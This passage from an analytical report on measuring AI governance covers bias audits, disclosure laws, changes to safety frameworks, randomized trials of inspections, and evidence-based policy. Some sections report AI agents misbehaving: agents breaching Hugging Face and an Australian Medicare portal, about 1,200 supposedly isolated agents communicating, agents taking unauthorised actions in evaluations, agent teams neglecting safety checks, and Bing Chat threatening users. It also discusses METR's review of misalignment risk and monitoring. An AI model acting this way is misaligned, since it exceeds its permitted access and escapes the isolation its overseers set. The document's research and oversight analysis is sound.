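Only the last two are within reach of an ordinary applicant. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audit reports that the students had missed, and one had stopped using the software for jobs in New York to comply.

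The published audits looked suspiciously good. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, an employer invites scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that level. In a companion study, however, people in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths test. Several of these people had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

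Employers have a financial reason not to publish evidence of bias. The fine for one violation is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, while published evidence of bias could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a similar incentive for AI developers that must disclose their training data. The penalty under California law is up to $2,500 per violation, so a developer might rationally choose to pay it rather than reveal something that leads to a copyright or privacy case.

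The city's enforcement did little to reveal such cases. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit of that enforcement, which the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 of the published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department also relied on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department, so a small number of complaints was very weak evidence of compliance.

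### Public and private exemptions

Whether an outsider can tell if a missing document breaks the law depends largely on whether the facts that determine an exemption are public. Under Local Law 144, the exemption depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score, which is private. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, and when they must do so depends on the model's release date, which is public. Models released since 2 August 2025 need a summary straight away, while older ones have until August 2027.

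Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively for public summaries of training content and had found only five by 12 January 2026. A model's release date shows whether a missing summary is a violation or not due yet. People may still argue about whether an updated model counts as a new one, but that question is much narrower than how a recruiter weighs a score. Blankvoort and colleagues also developed 242 measures of the summaries' quality. A reader can judge whether a summary is clear and complete, but checking whether it is correct may require access to the training data.

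Secrecy causes a different problem under California's SB 53. An early version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Legislators removed that duty, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers now send summaries to the state in confidence, so an outsider can't tell whether a developer filed one as required or never wrote it. The state could publish a list of the companies that have filed summaries without revealing their contents.

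Legal researchers face the same difficulty when they look for rules. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, recorded a "confirmed absence" only after someone had searched every type of official source and an outside expert could suggest nothing further. Otherwise they wrote "coverage uncertain". Studies of compliance could make the same distinction by reporting how many organisations complied, how many didn't, and how many the researchers couldn't classify.

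### Scores for transparency

Some researchers measure how much AI companies disclose, whether or not a law requires it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the computing power used in training. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

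Part of that fall reflects a change in how the researchers measured transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that 2025 was the first year they revised the indicators. The group of companies also changed. In 2024 every company submitted a report on itself, often revealing things it had never published, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13. One of those six, Mistral, lost 37 points, the largest fall of any company. The missing report may explain some of that fall but not all of it, because Anthropic was also among the six and lost only 5. The best evidence of a real decline is information that a company used to disclose and no longer does. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

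Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on the index than those that hadn't. *MÖVE* (2026), a German comparison of 39 models, reports a similarly small difference in transparency, with a mean of 27.6 for models from signatories and 26.3 for the rest. Almost all of that difference came from information about how customers may use the models, which companies that sell access need to provide anyway. Neither result measures compliance with the code, because signatories owe some of their duties to the EU's AI Office rather than the public.

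Safety grades don't measure compliance either. Mistral signed the code, yet came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers grade companies on subjects such as risk assessment and governance. A company can keep every promise in a code and still get a poor grade if the reviewers expect more than the code does.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

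SB 53 requires each large developer to follow a safety framework it writes itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside checks on whether companies do so remain limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and there are no standardised external audits.

A further problem is that people can disagree about what a framework requires. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public dispute under the law, in which the Midas Project made an allegation against OpenAI over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against deception and sabotage for any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work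 independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI said its tests showed no such independence, but also that it had no definitive way to measure independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

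A company that writes its own rules can benefit from writing them vaguely. SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about compliance, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an unclear framework makes a mistaken reading easier to defend. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that the companies both write their own standards and judge whether they have met them.

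They can also change those standards. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced individual commitments through 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. For each one, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

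Companies gave an account of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They clearly announced 140 of these changes. For another 134, they mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not how it had changed. They did not mention the remaining 118. So 64 per cent of the changes were at least partly hidden from someone who relied on the account, including 30 per cent that were completely hidden. Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Companies failed to clearly announce 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

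These percentages are uncertain. An AI model, Claude, did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models checked a sample and agreed with Zhu 76 per cent of the time on whether a change was announced, partly announced or unannounced. A late review moved 84 changes from "unannounced" to "partly announced", which did not affect the 64 per cent but lowered the other figure considerably.

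Most of these omissions are legal. SB 53 requires a company that makes a "material modification" to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, and the EU code calls for a record of how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a list of every change. One possible exception is xAI's June 2026 revision, in which Zhu found 44 material changes and no published account of them. Zhu doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law, and SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", but an investigator could reasonably ask xAI where its justification is.

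Some revisions also make a commitment harder to test. Google DeepMind had set a risk threshold for acceleration in AI research and given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of what would cross it. It later removed the number and the dates, but its announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu recommends that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction. A copy of the framework with every edit marked would also help. For one Anthropic revision, the marked copy showed all five material changes, but readers could not identify two of them from the written summaries.

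### What one case can refute

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 each disproved a universal claim. One was the July breach of Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, so the claim that the test kept its agents isolated is false.

In June, another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The case shows that AI companies do not always tell governments promptly when an agent breaches government systems.

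Neither case alone shows which part of the procedure failed. If OpenAI's staff followed every step of the plan for isolating the agents, the compliance claim was true and the plan was inadequate. If they skipped a step, the compliance claim was false and the plan was not properly tested. The company's records of how it set up the test could show which happened. The Australian delay could likewise mean that OpenAI discovered the breach late or that it was slow to report it. Better monitoring would help with late discovery, while a reporting deadline would help with slow reporting.

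Single cases also give little information about how often a procedure fails. Schwab and colleagues cite a more useful figure from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions across ten evaluation runs. Because it gave the number of runs, it can find out whether this happens less often in later tests. A list of incidents without the number of tests doesn't allow that comparison, and it can make a company that looks carefully for problems seem worse than one that doesn't.

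### An outside review of a claim of low risk

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed parts of them with access to non-public material. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report, with an appendix explaining how the two differed. Readers often cannot see what has changed when companies revise their own frameworks.

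Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages and covered three kinds of risk, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. METR's October review dealt with one of them, misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The case for low risk therefore becomes weaker with each more capable model.

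METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. That makes its agreement weaker evidence. Suppose a reviewer would agree with a claim of low risk nine times in ten if it were true and six times in ten if it were false. Someone who gave the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true should raise that only to 60 per cent after hearing that the reviewer agreed.

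The review was more informative about Anthropic's monitoring of its models. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Only someone with access to those examples could have found this out.

### Does auditing reward paperwork?

The British accounting professor Michael Power made the best-known objection to audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the policies, signatures and files that are supposed to control it. Organisations respond by producing better files. The audit reassures people, but the work may be no better, and staff may have less time to do it.

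AI governance shows signs of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on how thoroughly their frameworks cover a list of criteria, and a company could raise its score by writing a better document. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines tools meant to help companies follow the Act. Many of them help a company classify its system but don't help it produce evidence. Even the list of changes Zhu recommends could become a formality if a company marked every edit and left readers to find the important ones.

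The usual reply is that auditors can examine conduct as well as documents. The Comptroller's staff in New York did this by making test calls to the helpline, and improving the department's files would not have changed where those calls went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of the safety and security practices of leading AI companies.

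The reply is convincing but incomplete. This kind of audit costs more and needs access that companies may refuse, and outside auditors can be dishonest. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found false data from both third-party auditors and the companies they checked. Regulators can guard against this by repeating some of the audits themselves. The claim that better audits also change how companies behave is an effect claim, so testing it requires a comparison group.

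The wording of a law determines how lax an audit can be. Schwab and colleagues count a legal provision as evaluation or verification only if it directs a particular actor to measure or check something and specifies what. A duty to hold an annual audit doesn't count if the law doesn't specify what the auditor must examine. Local Law 144 would meet this minimum requirement because it specifies the selection rates that the auditor must calculate. But according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), it still leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

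A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who confirms only that a company has a framework will support Power's argument. A better audit would take a sample of model releases and use the company's internal records to check which safeguards were running on each release date. Even that audit would not have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the two sides disagreed mainly about what OpenAI had promised to do.

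## Testing whether a procedure works

When Illinois's auditors start work in 2028, they may find that every large developer followed its safety framework. Legislators still wouldn't know whether the frameworks had made AI safer. To find out, they would need a comparison group of similar cases in which developers didn't follow a framework.

Finding similar cases is the hard part. Companies that adopt a safety procedure by choice may have been more careful to begin with, while officials often impose one on companies that have just had an accident. Random assignment deals with both problems because the two groups then differ at the start only by chance, and chance differences matter less as the groups get larger. Sometimes a lottery, a boundary or a start date separates similar cases without anyone planning a study. Researchers call this a natural experiment, and its results are more reliable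 when the separation is closer to random.

Much of the best evidence on procedures like those in AI laws comes from factories, restaurants and hospitals.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose a client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a different arrangement. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, randomly assigning 233 to the new arrangement and leaving 240 under the old one.

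Under the new arrangement, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit if their readings were among the closest to the engineers', and 35,000 if they were in the least accurate quarter.

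The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some plants under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had falsely reported plants as within the legal limit 29 per cent of the time, often by recording a figure just inside it. The new arrangement cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the result held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms taking the new jobs.

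The plants also polluted less under the new arrangement. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation is a typical distance between a reading and the average). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

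Counting audit reports would not have revealed any of these effects, including the change in the reports' content. In the first year, 70 per cent of plants under the new arrangement filed a report, against 74 per cent of the others. In the second year, the figures were 70 and 64 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A higher fee, for example, would do little if nobody repeated the readings, since a plant could still pay the auditor on the side for a good report.

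### Inspections drawn by lot

Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, which biases simple comparisons in opposite directions. Inspections can look harmful when researchers compare inspected workplaces with others, because the inspected ones have more injuries. But injuries, like traffic deaths in Connecticut, tend to fall after a sudden rise, which makes inspections look effective in a before-and-after comparison.

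From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which let researchers test whether inspections work. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, describes a study of these inspections that Levine conducted with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent, with no detectable harm to sales, employment or the firms' survival.

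Levine overstated slightly in saying that the team had analysed the inspections "the way scientists analyze a clinical trial". The US Department of Labor, which reviewed the study, notes that the team had no list of the firms that were in the lottery but weren't drawn, so it built a comparison group from uninspected firms of the same kind. A few of those firms may have been drawn and then skipped, because inspectors had some discretion. The department rates the evidence as "moderate", its rating for a good study without random assignment.

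The choice of measure mattered as much as the comparison group. Employers keep their own injury logs, but inspectors often find them incomplete and order firms to improve them, so an inspection can raise recorded injuries even if actual injuries don't increase. In the late 1980s, recorded injuries at very large factories more than doubled after the federal regulator, OSHA, fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. Levine's team therefore used insurance claims instead of employer logs. California will have the same difficulty if it tightens SB 53 and incident reports increase, because the increase could mean that there are more incidents or only that developers are reporting them more honestly.

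The three researchers later studied a federal programme that had a complete list of the workplaces in its lottery. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, the sample had 13,251 workplaces. Those that OSHA drew had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries than those it did not, counting the year of the draw and the three years after it. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 per cent of the time, so the foundation calls the result suggestive rather than strong.

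That 3 per cent is the effect of being drawn, which is smaller than the effect of an inspection. OSHA inspected only about 80 per cent of the workplaces it drew, and within three years it had also inspected 24 per cent of the others. Being drawn therefore raised the chance of inspection by only 56 percentage points. Dividing 3 by 0.56 suggests that an inspection prevents about 5 per cent of serious injuries, though this is rough because the extra inspections came later. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that an inspection reduces serious injuries by 9 per cent over five years. The 3 per cent figure is somewhat more trustworthy because the researchers registered that analysis in advance. It is also more useful to a legislator deciding whether to fund the programme, since a real programme will miss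 some of its targets too.

Johnson and colleagues also used the lottery results to estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most.

### Food inspectors and restaurant grades

Inspectors can be inconsistent. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, ran an experiment with the health department for Seattle and King County. Half the food inspectors, chosen at random, reviewed one another's work for more than four months. Pairs visited the same premises, scored them separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed about identical conditions 60 per cent of the time. The department used those disagreements to write guidance and plan training.

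Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in the two groups had made on their own. Peer review increased the number of violations they found by 17 to 19 per cent and seemed to make their inspections more consistent. The county made peer review permanent. The experiment measured only what inspectors wrote down, not whether diners were any safer.

A second experiment in King County did measure illness. From 2017 the county required restaurants to display a grade based on their inspections, a disclosure rule much like some proposed for AI. Because officials were unwilling to leave any area out, Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, divided the county into four areas and randomised the order in which grading began. Areas still waiting for grading served as the comparison group. This approach, called a stepped-wedge design, cost the government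 little and caused no real delay.

The grades had no appreciable effect on foodborne illness, hospital admissions or how restaurants handled food. An earlier study had attributed a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions to grading in Los Angeles, but there had been a record salmonella outbreak in southern California shortly before, so admissions would probably have fallen anyway.

After the county began grading restaurants, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but a separate team that observed restaurants without grading them saw no matching improvement in the kitchens. The county's records alone would have made grading look successful. In *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, Ho and Elias (2019) say the most likely explanation is that inspectors became more lenient once a citation could lower a restaurant's grade. They expected the county to keep the grades regardless of the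 evidence, because the public liked them. Auditors of AI developers might also become more lenient if their findings feed into a public score.

### A checklist that almost everyone used

In 2009 researchers reported that deaths after surgery had fallen by almost half at eight hospitals that adopted a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). The checklist has the surgical team confirm the patient's identity, for example, and check that any necessary antibiotics have been given. Britain's National Health Service began a national checklist programme within weeks, and the WHO estimated that the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. From July 2010, Ontario made its hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist.

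*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before checklists were introduced with the three months after, covering more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (2009 study) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
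| 101 Ontario hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, although after June 2010 the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise, which rules out anything like the halving found in 2009 but not a smaller benefit. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was real, about 60 fewer people died in those three months, a very worthwhile benefit from such a simple measure. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by the same researchers, says that the checklists "were not effective in Ontario", which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

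Both studies were before-and-after comparisons with no control group. The Ontario study was more reliable mainly because it included nearly every hospital. Complications fell significantly at six of the 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three, when chance alone would produce two or three of each. If each hospital had been studied separately, a team at one of the six could have published an impressive result, and readers would not have known that the other 95 had no significant improvement.

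Ontario hospitals reported following the safety checklist almost perfectly but gained little, perhaps because they didn't really follow it. Critics of the Ontario study thought that hospitals had exaggerated their compliance and that staff had gone through the list grudgingly. Evidence from elsewhere gives this some support. Colorado hospitals said that checklists were standard practice, but a statewide survey found inconsistent use. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) confirmed the problem by using observers in operating theatres. At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed the list in only 39 per cent of operations.

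Another possibility is that the checklist required steps that staff already took. Ontario's hospitals had long been required to verify a patient's identity and mark the site of the operation, and monitoring oxygen levels had been normal for decades. Staff can comply perfectly with a procedure like that without it having any effect. The same would be true of an AI safety framework that required only the tests a developer was already running.

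Comparing operations with and without a completed checklist doesn't settle whether the checklist works, because staff are most likely to skip it in an emergency, when patients are already more likely to die. This could explain why, at the Dutch hospital, the risk of death fell only among patients whose checklist was complete.

A randomised trial would avoid that problem. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran one with a stepped-wedge design at two Norwegian hospitals, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Complications fell from about 20 per cent to about 12, so the checklist seems able to help in some hospitals. How much it helps probably depends on what staff did before and how seriously they take the checklist, so "checklists work" is too broad a claim to be worth testing.

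### When people judge their own tools

Ontario's compliance figures came from the hospitals themselves. People can be just as unreliable about the effects of something they use every day. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, and random assignment decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster. In fact it had made them 19 per cent slower. (The beginners in the laboratory trial also misjudged how much AI was helping.)

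The 19 per cent figure is out of date because it describes the tools of early 2025. METR tried again with newer tools, and in February 2026 it estimated that AI cut the time returning developers needed by about 18 per cent, though the range of uncertainty still included no effect. It also warned that the new data were unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, which were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. A comparison group needs people willing to work without the tool, and few of them may be left by the time it is in general use.

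### Safety leads in teams of AI agents

AI agents are easier to experiment on than people, because a researcher can give the same task to the same team many times and change one rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Nobody could have met both goals with the data provided, so the agents had to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

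A team had one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the software. With the Mythos Preview model, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than software written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with the other two models. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of organising the team, running each about 30 times with every model.

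| Change to the team | Average gain in cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Manager writes a safety document first | 15 |
| One programmer becomes safety lead | 26 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 |
| A single agent replaces the team | 24 |

Having a safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it, worked better with some models than with others. Only the lead and the document together reliably closed the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

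This procedure has little in common with the one in King County except the name "peer review," so the different results don't contradict each other. The food inspectors scored the same premises independently, and the department turned their disagreements into new guidance. The AI reviewers approved or rejected single pieces of work, and nothing they learned carried over to the next run. A legislator who read that "peer review works" in one report and "peer review fails" in another would need to know which procedure each report describes.

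Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it was missing sepsis cases, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically account for 84 per cent of the gap. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between teams, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. The AI model that identified the behaviours in the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

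The results also varied widely between tasks. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore couldn't safely infer from one task how its agents would behave on another. All the models came from one developer, and the tasks were simulations. Even so, a rule that every team of agents must have a safety lead now has better evidence behind it than most rules for AI companies.

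### Compared with what?

Srinivasan and colleagues judged their teams against a single agent, which a company could use instead. Many proposals use a standard that nobody could meet. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz described a "nirvana" approach to policy, now called the nirvana fallacy, in which people find that a real arrangement falls short of an ideal one and conclude that the real one is inefficient. *Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) finds three forms of this mistake in writing on AI: assuming that government will do better because companies do badly, ignoring what a rule will cost, and expecting people to behave better than they do.

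For example, a law might require a person to approve an AI system's decisions because the system makes mistakes. But people make mistakes too, and a reviewer can overrule correct decisions as easily as wrong ones. A fair test would randomly assign cases to the AI system alone, a person alone, or the AI system with a human reviewer, and then count the errors in each group. Human review may not reduce errors, given that the food inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time.

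In Gujarat, auditors falsely reported about 6 per cent of readings as within the limit under the new arrangement, compared with 29 per cent under the old one. The regulator was choosing between these two arrangements, so the new one should be judged against the old one rather than against an ideal auditor.

Zhang makes a similar mistake in the other direction, comparing a real government with an ideal market. Zhang writes that AI companies under enough market pressure will reduce the risks of their systems "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". In the real market, Zhu found that companies weakened or removed existing safety commitments far more often than they strengthened them.

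A voluntary scheme can also look effective because of whom it admits. Levine's example is a federal programme that recognises safe workplaces. Its members have far fewer injuries than the average for their industries, but a workplace can't join or stay unless its injury rate is below average. Regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets selected companies test products under supervision and sometimes with relaxed rules, have the same problem. If officials admit the best-prepared applicants, those companies would probably have done well anyway. When there are more qualified applicants than places, the regulator could choose among them by lottery and track both the companies admitted and those turned away.

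### Only a dozen companies

Drawing lots is much less useful for testing rules on frontier developers, because there are only about a dozen of them. If six followed a rule and six didn't, one company's unusual year could decide the result. The companies also hire each other's staff, copy each other's practices and race to release models, so a rule that binds six of them will change what the other six do. The King County study had a milder version of this problem, since one restaurant's grade can affect its competitors. This was one of the reasons it randomised whole areas instead of single restaurants, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't be separated that way because they compete in the same market.

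Most AI laws also apply to every covered company from the same day. A state could phase a rule in and randomise the order in which companies become subject to it, as King County did, but the effect would have to appear before the rule covered the last companies. By then the technology might be quite different. In the sepsis task, the gap that a safety lead was supposed to close ranged from 1 to 59 points among models from a single company, so a result from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

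California and New York don't provide a natural experiment on reporting deadlines, because the same companies are subject to both states' rules. Even if New York's shorter deadline made companies report much faster, they might send their reports to California just as quickly, so a comparison of the two states could miss the effect.

One provision does separate the companies, since only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can be fined. Researchers could compare developers just above that threshold with developers just below it. This is often a good natural experiment when hundreds of firms are near the threshold, but here there might be two or three.

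Companies have more room to run experiments. A developer that runs thousands of agent tasks could randomly choose which ones get a safety lead or a second reviewer, and have an outsider count the failures. This would test whether the safeguard works, but not whether a reluctant company would use it properly if the law required it. Ontario's checklists may have failed because they were required but not used properly.

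Evidence from other industries has to fill some of the gap, but some of it should transfer better than the rest. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to expect that AI auditors will be more honest if the companies they audit don't choose and pay them, because auditors in either industry have a motive to please a company that could hire them again. It is a much weaker reason to expect safer AI, because nobody has an instrument that measures how close a developer is to a catastrophe. In Gujarat, engineers could return to the same outlet days later and measure the same pollutant, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity.

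## Acting before the evidence is complete

Nobody can run the Gujarat experiment on a dozen AI companies, so legislators often have to decide on a rule before they know whether it works or how large the danger is. Governor Newsom gave a lack of evidence as one reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, writing that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) counters that officials who demand too much evidence before they act can make that evidence harder to get.

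### Evidence that never arrives

Companies choose what to publish about their own failures. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, though such a report would have helped other researchers. Harms that are hard to measure also get less study, and many of the people who study AI work for AI companies or take money from them.

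A long run without accidents can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if every flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹).

Casper and colleagues take their main historical examples from tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, when the US Congress was considering smoking and health, a cancer doctor told it to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print both passages beside one from a 2024 letter to Newsom about AI and invite readers to guess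 which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that people who ask for more evidence about AI are wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the doctor was asking Congress to disregard strong evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which delay did harm, and a fair count would include false alarms.

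The main argument of Casper and colleagues doesn't depend on the analogy. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules address that lack of understanding.

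"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for evidence-seeking rules, which are meant primarily to produce information about a risk. It also reports whether Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States had met each goal by February 2025.

| Goal | Jurisdictions that had fully met it (of 7) |
|---|---|
| A public institute that studies AI risks | 5 |
| Registration of frontier models | 3 |
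| Basic facts about each model and its intended uses | 1 |
| Internal risk assessments | 3 |
| Independent risk assessments | 0 |
| Plans for reducing risks to society | 1 |
| Reports on use and effects after release | 1 |
| Description of security measures | 1 |
| Records of computing power | 0 |
| Description of shutdown procedures | 1 |
| Access to all these documents for officials and, with redactions, the public | 0 |
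| Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers | 0 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 1 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 2 |
| Incident reports | 2 |

That makes 21 out of a possible 105. The count is out of date for the United States, where California and New York have since passed laws requiring reporting and Illinois has passed one requiring audits.

Most of the goals concern documents because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a design fault can help the other side in a lawsuit, and Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which Ford lost, as a precedent. They expect a badly drafted process rule to make some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended, and they consider that negligible beside the risks.

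This seems right for registering a model but too optimistic for some other goals. An independent risk assessment can be expensive and can delay a release. Calling a rule evidence-seeking also implies that it will produce evidence, which may be false. For example, California's reporting duty counts as evidence-seeking, but it produced no report of the Hugging Face breach.

### Where the two sides differ

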